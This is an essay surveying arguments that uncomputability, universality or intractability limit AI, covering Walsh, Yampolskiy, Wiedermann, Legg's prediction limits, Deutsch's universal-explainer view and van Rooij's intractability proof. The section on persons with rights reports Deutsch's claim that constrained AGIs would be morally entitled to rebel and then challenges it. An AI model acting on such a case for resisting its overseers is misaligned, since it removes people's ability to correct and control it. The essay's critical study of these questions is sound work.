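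No program computes *S*(*n*) for every *n*. If one did, we could find out whether a machine with *n* states ever stops on a blank tape by computing *S*(*n*) and running the machine for that many steps. If it was still running, it would never stop. This would solve the halting problem for blank tapes, which is undecidable too. Any computable function that was always at least as large as *S*(*n*) would work equally well, so no such function exists either. *S* eventually overtakes every computable function.

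People are no better off than machines. To find *S*(6), they would have to work out whether each six-state machine that is still running will ever stop. For one of them, nicknamed Antihydra, the answer depends on a question about whole numbers that resembles the Collatz conjecture, which mathematicians have failed to prove since the 1930s.

For larger numbers of states, the usual methods of proof eventually fail. In 2016 Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson described a machine with fewer than 8,000 states that presumably runs forever. If the standard axioms of set theory are consistent, nobody can use them to prove that it does, or to determine *S* for that number of states. A mathematician could adopt stronger axioms, but a computer could use them too.

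Viliam similarly argued that the size of the answer for six states may stop an AI from finding it, but that it stops people too. If a machine worked out *S*(6) before we did, it would be ahead of us on this problem, even though the function would still be uncomputable.

### What faster machines gain

The computer scientist Toby Walsh makes a more careful argument from undecidability in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). He doubts that machines which redesign themselves will become exponentially more intelligent, as believers in the singularity expect. One of his reasons is that even exponential improvement is too slow for some problems, and that "no amount of growth in performance will make undecidable problems decidable".

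The truth-table test illustrates the first half of this. If a computer can just finish the table for a formula with 30 variables, one that is a billion times faster could finish a table for only 60 variables in the same time. For the halting problem, the faster computer would detect sooner that a program stops. If a program never stops, the faster computer would run a billion times as many steps in the same time without establishing that.

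Walsh expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years, and he doesn't conclude that AI is harmless. He wanted people to start planning for its effects on work and war. He also grants that much of complexity theory is about the worst case, whereas AI researchers often use heuristics, rules of thumb that work well enough in practice. But he adds that heuristics have limits too, and that even a superhuman intelligence will be unable to solve some classes of problem well, even approximately. This is probably right, but it is a reason for calm only if a machine must solve problems from those classes before it can do great harm, and Walsh doesn't try to show that.

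Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, agrees with Walsh about the mathematics but denies that it matters. In *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), he replies that a machine doesn't have to solve undecidable problems to be a superintelligence (a machine that far exceeds the best human performance in practically every intellectual field). He adds that there are plenty of solvable problems at every level of difficulty. A machine that kept improving would therefore always have harder problems to move on to.

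The rest of Yampolskiy's reply is weaker, and his main point is good enough without it. He suggests that machines could avoid most of the limits by switching to quantum computing or to some undiscovered form of hypercomputation. Quantum computers wouldn't help with undecidable problems, and nobody knows how to build a hypercomputer.

He had himself argued in 2015 that some problems can't be solved by any amount of intelligence. He also pointed to draughts (checkers), which a team led by Jonathan Schaeffer solved in 2007. Perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, so a player who already plays perfectly gains nothing from extra intelligence against a perfect opponent. People had already come close to perfect play. Marion Tinsley, the draughts champion, lost only a handful of games in more than 40 years. In chess, by contrast, the best programs easily beat the best people.

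The risk depends on how far machines can surpass humans at the tasks that give a machine power over people. Walsh sees no reason to suppose that human intelligence is close to the limit, or that the limit is far beyond us. We can't work out the distance from undecidability. Draughts and chess, for example, are both finite and therefore decidable, and only experience showed how much better than the human champions a machine could play.

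*AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) sorts more than 30 objections to worrying about AI into groups. Undecidability has no entry of its own. Computational limits come up under the claim that machines can't improve themselves, and Yampolskiy answers in one sentence that such limits are no problem if they lie above human abilities. He also reproduces a list by the AI researcher Stuart Russell of "instantly regrettable remarks" by colleagues. One is that no physical quantity can be infinite, including intelligence, so people needn't worry about superintelligence. Both objections are mistaken because a limit can exist and still be very high.

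This is evidence that one safety researcher considered the argument and thought a sentence or two was enough to answer it, but it does not show what safety researchers in general think.

### Wiedermann's levels of intelligence

The computer scientist Jiří Wiedermann has tried to derive a limit on intelligence from mathematics. *On Super-Turing Computing Power and Hierarchies of Artificial General Intelligence Systems* (Wiedermann, 2010) describes an infinite hierarchy of AI systems, each able to solve strictly more problems than those below it. In 2012, Wiedermann used this hierarchy to argue that there will be no superintelligence. *Algorithmic iteration for computational intelligence* counts arguments of this kind among the "more technically challenging" ones against superintelligence.

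Wiedermann notes that a mind, unlike a textbook Turing machine, exchanges information with its surroundings while it runs, changes over time, and has no fixed moment at which it must finish. He models it as a Turing machine that receives an endless stream of symbols and can also ask for *advice*, a string of symbols from outside. The advice need not be computable, but it may depend only on how many symbols the machine has read, not on which ones.

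A Turing machine given suitable advice can solve the halting problem. For programs of length *n*, the advice is a busy beaver, the program of that length that runs longest before stopping. The machine runs the busy beaver alongside the program in question. If that program is still running after the busy beaver has stopped, it will never stop.

The hierarchy arises because more advice lets a machine solve more problems. Wiedermann places human intelligence in it, with infinitely many levels of superintelligence above. He specifies the position using the arithmetical hierarchy, which classifies problems by how "there is" and "for every" alternate in their definitions. The halting problem is on the first level, because a program stops if *there is* a step at which it stops. Telling whether a program stops on only finitely many inputs is on the next level, called Σ₂, because this is true if *there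 is* a number such that, *for every* larger input and *every* number of steps, the program has not stopped.

Wiedermann proposes as a thesis, without claiming to have proved it, that human-level intelligence reaches no higher than Σ₂. Part of his evidence is that machines that may revise their answers, such as the self-correcting machine for the halting problem, belong at this level. He thinks mathematicians facing a hard question are in much the same position. But the difficulty of some problems in Σ₂ grows like the busy beaver function, faster than any computable function, so exponential growth in computing power will never be enough to master them, let alone problems at higher levels. He concludes that machines may reach the human level but will not exceed it.

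The argument's weak point is that it infers how intelligent a system is from its level in the hierarchy. The levels classify systems by what they could solve with unlimited time, so two systems on the same level can perform very differently in practice. For example, a person could carry out a chess program's instructions by hand and, in principle, find every move the program finds. At one minute per position, working through 100 million positions would take the person about 190 years, while a fast program would take seconds. Wiedermann's classification does not distinguish between these two players, although the program would clearly be stronger.

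It is also unclear whether human beings come anywhere near Σ₂, which Wiedermann gives only as an upper limit. One reason for doubt is his own view that any system of fixed, finite size, which would include a brain at a given moment, is equivalent to a machine with finitely many states. Such a machine can do less than a Turing machine, which has an unlimited tape. The greater power in his model comes from the advice, but he admits he has proved only that suitable advice exists as a mathematical object, and nobody knows a realistic way to obtain it.

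Finally, Wiedermann uses an unusual definition of superintelligence: the ability to solve problems that the human mind can't solve even in principle. He allows that future machines will solve the problems we can solve in principle, substantially faster and more reliably than we do. A machine that did this for all such problems would be a superintelligence by the ordinary definition, so his conclusion is compatible with what people worry about. Yampolskiy includes an almost word-for-word version of Wiedermann's conclusion in a list of objections that he leaves for later work.

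### An ideal agent that no one can build

A stronger case for taking uncomputability seriously concerns intelligence itself. No computer can run AIXI, the best-known mathematical model of a perfectly intelligent agent, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised around 2000.

AIXI extends an earlier method of prediction called Solomonoff induction. Suppose we have seen the symbols 010101. The method considers every program that could have produced them and gives a program of ℓ bits the weight 2 to the power −ℓ. To predict the next symbol, it adds up the weights of the programs that would print a 0 next and those that would print a 1. If a program that alternates forever takes 20 bits, and one that prints 010101 and then only 1s takes 30 bits, the shorter program has 1,024 times the weight. In AIXI, the programs describe possible environments that respond to the agent's actions and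 sometimes give it rewards. At each step, AIXI uses the same weights to calculate the expected total reward of each action and takes the action with the highest.

Applying this method exactly requires knowing which programs would produce the symbols seen so far. Some programs run forever without printing the next symbol, and no general procedure can distinguish these from programs that are merely slow, so the halting problem prevents exact prediction.

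One might hope for a shorter, computable method that is nearly as general. Legg (2006), in *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proved that there isn't one. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, considered programs that read a string of 0s and 1s and guess the next symbol. A predictor *learns* an endless sequence if, from some point on, all its guesses are right. It may use as much time and data as it likes. The proof is short:

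1. Take any predictor *p*. Ask it for the first symbol and write down the opposite. Show *p* that symbol, ask for the next one, and again write down the opposite. Continue in this way forever.
2. The resulting sequence is computable, and *p* guesses every symbol wrong. So no computable predictor learns every computable sequence.
3. The program that generates the sequence consists of *p* and a few extra instructions, so it is only slightly longer than *p*.
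4. Suppose that *p* can learn every sequence that some program of at most *n* bits generates. It can't learn the sequence from step 1, so the shortest program for that sequence must be longer than *n* bits. Since *p* is almost as long as that program, *p* must itself be about *n* bits long or longer.

Legg also showed that about *n* bits are enough. With roughly 40 bits more than a million, plus a fixed overhead, a predictor can learn every sequence that has a program of up to a million bits. Legg, Poland and Zeugmann (2008) later concluded in *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models* that there is no hope of a general learning algorithm that people could implement and that would learn all computable data.

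These limits apply to prediction, which is a large part of intelligence, so they matter more than a curiosity like the busy beaver. They rule out the possibility that someone will discover a page of code that can learn anything.

Unsolvable problems don't rule out a dangerous machine. A powerful predictor has to be complex, which means its program has to be long. The human genome contains about 3 billion letters, which fit in less than a gigabyte, and whatever general ability to learn we inherit has to come from that. The files of today's large AI models are often hundreds of times bigger. Length alone doesn't make a program intelligent, but if general intelligence like ours requires a long program, engineers can already store one.

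The sequence that defeats *p* is also very special, because producing it requires running a copy of *p* and doing the opposite of what it predicts. An opponent could use this trick against a machine only by obtaining its program and running it at least as fast as the machine does. People trying to outwit a superior AI probably couldn't do this. The AI might be able to do it to another program, or even, roughly, to a person whose habits it knew well.

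A related argument, often made against general intelligence, is that the "no free lunch" theorems rule out a general-purpose algorithm. The theorems show that all learning algorithms perform equally well on average if every possible problem is equally likely. For example, if all sequences of ten coin tosses are equally likely, the first nine tosses don't help in guessing the tenth. *No Free Lunch versus Occam’s Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) explains that Solomonoff induction and AIXI appear to be exceptions because they favour problems with more structure instead of treating all problems as equally likely. The world has a great deal of structure, since otherwise evolving a brain would have been no use.

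How far a real machine falls short of AIXI is therefore an empirical question. No theorem establishes how far the best computable agent falls short of the ideal one, or how far humans do. Legg mentions several computable methods that can be regarded as approximations to Solomonoff induction, though in practice they are much less general and need more data. In 2011 Joel Veness and colleagues published an approximation to AIXI that learned to play a simplified version of Pac-Man from experience. It was far less capable than an ideal agent, and systems of quite different design have since done much better.

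Another of Legg's results limits the people studying a machine more than the machine itself. Beyond a moderate level of complexity, Gödel's theorem makes it hard to prove how powerful a given predictor is. Highly capable predictors may exist, but mathematicians may be unable to prove that any particular predictor is one of them. This is a problem for anyone who wants to know what a system can do before switching it on.

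### Turing machines and working systems

The philosopher and AI researcher Aaron Sloman doubts the assumption made so far, that theorems about Turing machines are the right place to look for the limits of AI. In *Beyond Turing Equivalence* (1996), he argues that the idea of a Turing machine is too general to explain how minds work. Many computations in this sense have nothing mental about them. Some aren't even processes, since a mathematician can treat a whole computation as an abstract structure, like a proof, in which nothing happens.

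Sloman took this further in *The irrelevance of Turing machines to artificial intelligence* (2002), where he traces computers to two much older lines of invention. One produced machines that automated physical processes such as weaving, and the other produced machines that operated on abstract things such as numbers. The modern computer combines the two, and Sloman sees important similarities between computers understood this way and animal brains. A Turing machine has no counterpart to most of what an engineer would care about in a loom or a brain, including physical control, energy use and timing.

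Petters and Jung (2021), in *Is the Church Turing Thesis a Red Herring For Cognitive Science?*, make a related complaint. The thesis is about functions, which a machine computes by taking an input, running undisturbed, and eventually producing an output. Early computers worked this way, but much modern software runs without end, reacts to events as they occur, and consists of many parts working at once on different computers. All the reasonable formal models of calculating functions are equivalent, but models of interacting systems differ in power, and nobody has found one that includes all the others. Petters and Jung stress that they are not proposing hypercomputation and that such systems compute no new functions.

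Wiedermann gives a simple example of the difference. Suppose a machine receives a series of requests and must reject any request that comes directly after one it accepted. A classical Turing machine can't do this, because it starts each calculation with a clean tape and so has no record of its last decision. If the input includes the whole history of requests, however, an ordinary Turing machine can give the right answer every time. Interaction changes what people find natural to ask of a machine and lets the machine influence what it is asked next, but it does not enable the machine to solve the halting problem.

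The halting problem seems rather remote from the purpose of a program that runs a power grid, which isn't supposed to stop and give an answer. Its operators want to know whether it reacts in time when a line fails, and a correct response that arrives a minute late may be worthless. A program that attacks the grid also has to act in time, faster than the grid's defenders. The theorems about what machines can never compute don't cover how fast that is.

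## The argument that no computer can outreach the human mind

Deutsch argues that AGI is possible by treating the brain as one universal computer among others. He uses the same idea to argue that AGI could match the human mind but never outreach it, because all universal computers can do the same things.

### Deutsch's argument

Deutsch made this argument in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), in reply to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had speculated that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a discussion on LessWrong, quotes the reply. Deutsch says that if our brains lack speed or memory, we can make up for it with computers, as people have done for centuries with pencil and paper. Rees could instead mean that our brains lack something no automation can supply. That would make part of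 the world inexplicable to us, a claim Deutsch considers no better than an appeal to the supernatural.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *David Deutsch* (2022), an interview with him, asked why AGIs would be no more fundamentally intelligent than people. Deutsch's answer has a part about hardware and a part about software:

1. Human brains are universal computers. They can run any program, within limits of speed and memory.
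2. People can raise both limits as far as any machine can, by using the same technology.
3. People can understand anything that can be explained.
4. So no AGI could stand to us as we stand to ants.

Someone might object that a mind needs special hardware for certain things, such as falling in love. Deutsch replies that any such part of the brain affects the rest only by sending electrical signals and changing chemical concentrations. A device that computed the same signals and chemical changes could do the same job, so a person born without that part could have the device added.

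### Two kinds of universality

The argument uses two kinds of universality. A machine is computationally universal if it can run every program. Deutsch calls a mind a universal explainer if it can come to understand everything that can be explained. He thinks minds do this by guessing at explanations, looking for faults in them and guessing again.

Computational universality does not entail explanatory universality. An ordinary laptop is a universal computer, but it cannot explain anything without the right program. Deutsch's remarks about apes imply the same. He told Patel that someone who made intricate changes to an ape's neurons could probably install a human mind there. This means the ape's hardware is good enough, yet he denies that apes can explain anything. On his account, people differ from apes mainly in their software, and we can learn nothing about that software from theorems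 about universal machines.

One participant in the LessWrong discussion makes a similar point with the Ackermann function, whose values grow enormously fast. With an endless notebook and endless time, he could probably compute a huge value of it, but he wouldn't understand the result in the sense of being able to fit it into a picture of the world. We can also understand something without being able to compute it. Deutsch's example is a law of physics that contains an uncomputable function. We couldn't work out all the function's values, which would limit our predictions, but we could still write it into the law and study its properties.

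Another participant objects that Deutsch never equated the two kinds of universality. That is correct. He argues separately that people can explain everything, so the Church-Turing thesis does not support that claim. Turing described a universal machine in full, which showed that such machines are possible. Nobody has described a program that can explain everything, and Deutsch thinks nobody yet knows how to write one.

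Walsh argued that human-level intelligence isn't special and that only our bias makes us think it is. Yampolskiy replied that some experts consider it special because of the Church-Turing thesis, which he takes to make human-level intelligence equivalent to a universal Turing machine. But the processor in a cheap phone is universal too, so universality alone can't make human intelligence special.

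### Whether people can explain everything

A phenomenon might have an ordinary explanation that is too difficult for us, just as quantum theory is too difficult for chimpanzees without being supernatural. Deutsch leaves out this possibility when he argues that if we can't understand something, either we lack the speed or memory or it is supernatural.

Deutsch would answer that chimpanzees can't explain anything, while people have crossed the last threshold. Computing has such a threshold, because adding instructions to a universal computer never lets it compute a new function. This is a theorem about computers, but the corresponding claim about explanation is a conjecture. Deutsch presents part of it as one in the book, where he says it is a guess that every true AI would be a universal explainer and allows that there could be other levels of universality.

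He also told Patel that no experiment could refute his view that all interesting problems are soluble. He defends it by asking anyone who calls a problem insoluble to explain why it is. This is a reasonable demand of someone who says, for example, that consciousness will always be a mystery. But our failure to name an idea that people can't grasp is weak evidence that no such ideas exist. As a LessWrong participant observes, people couldn't think of such an idea if there were one, and at most they would notice that they were confused.

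In the same discussion, one participant argues that only a machine with infinite memory is truly universal, and that a limit on how much we can hold in mind in effect limits which theories we can entertain. Another replies that people can create more memory whenever they need it. This is a good reply about calculation, since Turing's clerk can always fetch more paper, but understanding seems to require more than access to the paper. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which Kempe had failed to prove, by having a computer check well over a thousand cases. Mathematicians can follow any one case, but many complained that the proof gave them no insight into why four colours are enough.

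Yampolskiy's *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compares people to simpler types of machine. A machine with an expandable memory can check whether the brackets in any string match, but one with a fixed number of internal states can't, because it would have to count arbitrarily many open brackets. Yampolskiy argues that people will likewise fail to comprehend some of a superintelligence's explanations in practice, even if they could follow them given infinite time. The analogy is loose, because a superintelligence would have a finite memory too. Yampolskiy accepts Deutsch's point about what is possible in principle but denies that it helps people in practice.

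### Patel's objections

Two weeks before the interview, Patel published an essay, *Contra David Deutsch on AI*, in which he argues that the hypothesis can't explain why some animals are smart and some humans are stupid. In the interview, he asked Deutsch about several of these cases.

Patel began with an American literacy survey in which between 21% and 24% of adults were at the lowest level, unable to find the expiry date on a driving licence or add up a bank deposit slip. He asked whether such people could have invented quantum computing. Deutsch answered that a hardware defect couldn't be that common, so these people must lack knowledge or the wish to acquire it. He compared them to Brett Hall, a promoter of his ideas, who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn it. Deutsch's own relatives, forced to migrate, quickly learned languages they had never meant to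 speak.

Patel then cited identical twins who grew up in different families. Their IQ scores have a correlation of about 0.8, roughly the same as the correlation between scores when the same people are tested on different days. Deutsch suggested that parents might unknowingly respond to some unidentified feature of the twins' appearance. Patel replied that this feature would have to be subtle enough for researchers to have missed it, yet influential enough for different families to react to it in the same way. Deutsch is right that a correlation alone doesn't reveal its cause, but Patel's argument is stronger because inherited differences in how brains work are a simpler explanation than a feature nobody has found.

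Hall concludes from Deutsch's theory that everyone has an equal capacity to learn, according to the notes to *Episode 53* of a podcast that discusses Patel's essay. Inherited differences are a problem for that idea. The claim that people could understand anything given enough time and help is compatible with large differences in how fast they learn. Deutsch writes in the Oxford Martin School essay that an exceptionally creative person can be thousands of times as productive as most people. If minds with the same reach and similar brains can differ that much, an AGI with the same reach as ours could be thousands of times as productive as the best human minds.

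Patel then described a cat that opens a door by climbing onto a countertop and jumping on the handle, without having seen anyone do it that way. The cat seems to guess and then test its guess. If it has a limited form of creativity, perhaps ours is limited too. Deutsch attributed this behavior to a very sophisticated inherited program. A wolf chasing a rabbit dodges trees in an arrangement it has never met, without inventing anything. Neither animal can tell a story, which he regards as a typical creative act.

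This reply may save the theory, but it also implies that a system can cope with new situations without explaining anything. Patel asked whether someone could train such a system on financial history and use it to make a trillion dollars. Deutsch allowed that a machine for finding complicated trades might earn a fortune, but he credited the person who thought of it. He argued that most economic value comes from new ideas, such as the smartphone, and that only a person or an AGI could have them.

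The machine's owner would have the money and the power that comes with it, whoever deserves the credit. Deutsch's argument applies only to AGIs, so it sets no limit on programs that don't produce explanations. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom as saying that many machines and animals already perform at superhuman levels in narrow domains.

### One word fragment by hand

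Even if Deutsch is right about what people can understand, his argument sets aside differences in speed and memory, which can be very large.

A language model produces text one word fragment at a time. It chooses each fragment by doing arithmetic with its parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Many large models use only some of their parameters, called the active parameters, for any one fragment. Each active parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so a model with 49 billion of them needs about 98 billion operations per fragment. A person doing one operation a second without stopping would need about 3,100 years to produce a single fragment.

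A reply of ten words, or about 13 fragments, would take one person some 40,000 years of arithmetic. If all 8 billion people alive shared the work and lost no time coordinating, they would need well over two hours for a page. Each fragment would take them about 12 seconds, whereas a data centre produces many fragments every second.

These figures measure how much work it would take a person to emulate the model, which we can do according to Deutsch's premise about hardware. They don't measure how much better the model is at writing, since people can write a ten-word reply much faster by thinking of one themselves. Emulation wouldn't give the person the model's abilities in any useful sense. Like Searle in his room, someone could complete all 98 billion operations with no idea what the text was about. A LessWrong participant concludes that in such a case the understanding must lie in the combination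 of person and pencil, not in the person's brain alone.

*The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025) accuses Deutsch of confusing theoretical universality with actual performance. It compares his view to saying that all universal computers are equally capable, although real ones differ in memory and speed. Deutsch mentions these differences but expects technology to remove them.

Deutsch argues in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019) that early people already had our full mental potential, yet made almost no progress for hundreds of thousands of years because their cultures suppressed new ideas. His account illustrates how much minds of equal reach can differ in what they achieve, since early people's potential would not have protected them against a modern army.

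### Whether people could keep up

In the same essay, Deutsch calls it a fallacy to worry that AGIs would be uniquely dangerous because they could run on ever better hardware. He says that the same technology will speed up human thought, and that differences in speed and memory "can be equalized by technology". He points out that people have used tools to help them think since they invented writing and tallying.

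Giving an AGI more hardware may be as simple as running its program on more or faster chips, but nobody knows how to join a computer to a living brain so that the two think as one. If people use the computer as a separate tool, the brain soon becomes the bottleneck. Suppose a problem takes ten hours of thought, and a computer can do nine of those hours' work a million times faster. The person still needs an hour for the rest, so they finish only ten times sooner. An AGI running entirely on the faster hardware could do all ten hours of thinking in a fraction of a second.

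*The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* argues that even if engineers eventually learn to extend the brain, radical augmentation would create a different kind of intelligence, so it wouldn't prove the claim about human minds. One LessWrong participant accepts that, with slow and seamless additions to his brain, his future self could understand anything. But he says that future self couldn't explain it to him as he is now, any more than he could explain to himself in kindergarten what group theory implies for semiconductor physics.

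Deutsch could reply that children grow up, which would be enough to defend his claim about what human minds can ultimately reach. But safety also depends on the order of events. If AGIs arrive decades before anyone can extend a brain, people will have to deal with them using the brains they have now. Even once brain extensions exist, some people might not get them right away, or might not want them.

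AGIs might also have advantages other than speed and memory. Yampolskiy lists several, including work without breaks, easy copying, editable source code and the ability to share complex concepts directly. Deutsch argues in the 2019 essay that a running copy needs hardware, so an AGI that copied itself would have to share its possessions with the copy, and courts could fine a criminal AGI to reduce its resources. This would restrain an AGI with little money more than a rich one, or a company that could buy the chips to run a million copies.

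### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence in *Superintelligence* (2014):

- A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A mind that ran 10,000 times as fast as ours would fit a year of thinking into about 53 minutes.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing system across many general fields.
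- A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, in roughly the way that we are smarter than other animals.

Deutsch's claim about explanation is an argument against quality superintelligence. It doesn't rule out speed or collective superintelligence, since a fast copy of a human mind, or a billion cooperating copies, wouldn't need any ideas that people can't understand. His only argument against these is a prediction that technology will let people keep up.

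Even a quality superintelligence might think only thoughts that we could understand, but find good explanations sooner and with fewer false starts. Thousands of physics students learn general relativity every year, though hardly any of them could have discovered it. A machine that made comparable discoveries every week would be far more intelligent than we are by any ordinary standard, even if we could understand each one after a few years of study.

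Bostrom accepts something close to Deutsch's view of what minds can eventually achieve. He argues that each of the three forms of superintelligence could in time develop the technology to create the others, so all have the same indirect reach. If people can build any of them, we have that same indirect reach too. Bostrom still thinks superintelligence is dangerous, because the outcome of a conflict depends on what each side can do at the time.

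### Persons with rights

In the 2019 essay, Deutsch writes that AGIs could be very dangerous, "exactly as humans are". He sees them as the opposite of present-day AI. Programmers have improved chess programs by increasingly restricting the search to moves likely to win. An AGI could learn to win at chess too, but it could also decide to play for the most interesting position, invent another game or refuse to play.

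Deutsch considers a mind that can do this a person. He argued in 2012 that constraining its thoughts would be slavery. He now adds that an AGI treated this way would be morally entitled to rebel, and that sooner or later some would. His remedy is to give AGIs full human rights and membership of an open society. He compares fears of rogue AGIs to the old fear that rebellious young people will reject their elders' values, and sees no reason why an AGI raised among decent people should generally become an enemy of civilisation.

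This comparison assumes that an AGI would respond to its upbringing much as a child does. Children have evolved emotions, such as attachment to the people who raise them, and universality doesn't guarantee that an AGI would have these. An unconstrained AGI could be unsafe even if Deutsch is right that it would be wrong to constrain its thoughts.

He also argues that the more someone restricts a person's creativity to a single channel, the worse that person becomes at overcoming unforeseen difficulties. An AGI obsessed with one goal would therefore be a weaker opponent than people fear. His argument may hold for minds that others have crushed into obedience, but the physicists of the Manhattan Project worked towards one narrow goal and were extremely inventive about how to reach it.

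Deutsch told Patel that he would never say that we can't destroy ourselves, because that would contradict the universality of the human mind, which can make any number of wrong choices. An AGI could make them too. He doubts that people currently have the technology to end civilisation, and he thinks that growing knowledge has made us steadily safer. But when Patel asked about research that makes germs more dangerous, Deutsch agreed that it could in principle be reasonable to halt the work until laboratories were secure, though he was suspicious of stopping every laboratory. Someone who shares his optimism could take the same view of AGI research.

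Other writers have used his ideas more directly against concern about AI. *AGI Isn't Close*, an essay written for a prize competition, combines them with Karl Popper's philosophy of science and concludes that all the fear surrounding AGI is unnecessary. In a 2025 essay on the blog Deep Dish, a former believer in AI doom calls superintelligence an incoherent concept. The essay also rejects the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an agent's intelligence and its goals are independent. It argues that a mind able to explain anything could also find good moral explanations, so an AI more advanced than us would be morally better.

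The blogger admits that their faith in Deutsch's ideas wavers. One serious difficulty is that people, who are universal explainers on this theory, have worked on morality for thousands of years, yet by the essay's estimate they have bred and killed about 2 trillion animals since factory farming began. A young AI might likewise do serious damage before it became wise. In a follow-up, Deep Dish's *Highlights From the Comments on AI Doom*, the blogger reports changing their mind about one part of the argument after hundreds of people responded. An AI might also find the right moral explanation and ignore it, as people often do.

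## The argument that learning human-level intelligence takes too long to compute

Deutsch sets aside differences in speed and memory because he expects technology to remove them. Other sceptics base their argument on these limits. They accept that a program could in principle have every human ability, but argue that nobody could produce one in a realistic amount of time.

This position is easier to defend than the claim that human-level intelligence is uncomputable, because it assumes only ordinary physics and computers. Penrose's argument for uncomputability requires undiscovered physics in the brain. The position also avoids the objection that real tasks are finite and therefore computable, since a finite task can still take longer than the age of the universe.

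### Polynomial and exponential time

Computer scientists measure how hard a problem is by how the number of steps grows with the size of the input, *n*. A method takes polynomial time if the number of steps stays below some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*³. It takes exponential time if the number grows like 2 to the power *n*, which doubles whenever *n* increases by one. For a computer that performs a billion steps a second, the difference looks like this:

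| Size of input | Time for *n*³ steps | Time for 2ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 microsecond | 1 microsecond |
| 30 | 27 microseconds | 1 second |
| 60 | 0.2 milliseconds | 37 years |
| 100 | 1 millisecond | 40 trillion years |

A problem counts as tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time. The convention is rough, because a method that needs *n*¹⁰⁰ steps for an input of size *n* is useless in practice, but few natural problems require such a large exponent.

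Some problems seem hard to solve although their answers are easy to check. For example, a computer can quickly check whether a given combination of true and false values for 100 variables makes a formula true, but every known method for finding such a combination needs exponential time in the worst case. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check the evidence for a "yes" in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Researchers have identified thousands of NP-hard problems and found no polynomial-time method for any of them. Most believe none exists, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

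### Running a mind and finding one

Cognitive scientists already use time to test theories of the mind. According to the tractable cognition thesis, people have limited resources, so they must be able to exercise their abilities in a realistic amount of time. *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* gives the example of a process that needs millions of years and more particles than the universe contains, which could not plausibly explain human thought.

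The Church-Turing thesis makes it hard to argue that human-level intelligence would take too long to run. If thinking is computation, then brains already do it fast enough, and the extended Church-Turing thesis implies that another computer could do it without an exponential slowdown. A sceptic who accepts this has to argue instead that the program would take too long to find.

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to have proved that learning to behave like a human being from examples of human behaviour is intractable, meaning that it would take too long to compute. Iris van Rooij is a cognitive scientist at Radboud University in the Netherlands. She and her colleagues grant that human thought is a form of computation but, quoting the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that "possible in principle bakes no bread", they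 deny that anyone can recreate it in practice.

### The problem that Dr. Ingenia faces

The proof is about a fictional engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI by machine learning. Van Rooij and colleagues call the engineer's task AI-by-Learning. A situation *s* is a string of at most *n* bits, and a behaviour is a string of some fixed length. Out of the set *B* of all possible behaviours, a smaller set *B*ₛ contains those that a person might display in situation *s*. Dr. Ingenia can draw samples, each consisting of a situation and a human behaviour, from a probability distribution *D*. The task is to find a program *A*, no longer than *K* bits, such that

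Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*)

The left side is the probability that the program responds to a random situation as a person might. The fraction on the right is the success rate of picking behaviours at random, and ε(*n*) is a small margin. The margin may shrink as situations get more complex, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. If 10 out of 1,000 behaviours are human-like, random guessing succeeds 1% of the time. With *n* equal to 100 and a margin of 1/*n*², Dr. Ingenia's program has to succeed only 1.01% of the time.

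Van Rooij and colleagues make the engineer's task easier in other ways. The data contain no errors, and Dr. Ingenia can sample them without bias. The engineer can use any learning method, including one nobody has invented yet, and the method may usually fail, as long as its chance of success isn't negligible. A program that meets the standard is guaranteed to exist, and it may run quickly. Real engineers have none of these guarantees and work with messy text from the internet. Van Rooij and colleagues therefore present their result as a lower limit on how hard the real problem is.

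### The proof

They derive their result from another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which has no special connection to human thought. Someone receives a number *k* and samples, each consisting of an *n*-bit input and a one-bit answer, and must determine which of two cases holds, given a promise that one of them does. Either some fast program of at most *k* bits always gives the right answer, or no program of that size does noticeably better than tossing a coin.

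"Noticeably" has an exact meaning here. In the coin-tossing case, no program of the permitted size is right with a probability above ½ by more than 1 divided by 2 to the power *n*^(1−δ), where δ is a constant between 0 and 1. With *n* equal to 1,000 and δ to one half, the advantage is at most about 1 in 3 billion. The two cases could hardly be further apart, yet the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling them apart is intractable. The proof about AI then runs as follows:

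1. Suppose that some learning method solves AI-by-Learning in polynomial time.
2. Take any instance of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat its inputs as situations and its one-bit answers as behaviours, set *K* equal to *k*, and give the samples to the learning method.
3. Test the resulting program on fresh samples. Repeat the whole procedure many times and keep the program with the best score.
4. If a perfect program exists, the learning method will very probably produce at least one program that clearly beats a coin. If no program can beat a coin, the method can't produce one. So the best score reveals which case is true.
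5. All of this takes polynomial time, so Perfect-vs-Chance would be tractable. Hirahara proved that it isn't, so no such learning method exists.

Hirahara's result assumes that no fast method using randomness solves every problem in NP. This assumption, which is similar to P ≠ NP, is unproved, but hardly anyone disputes the conclusion for that reason.

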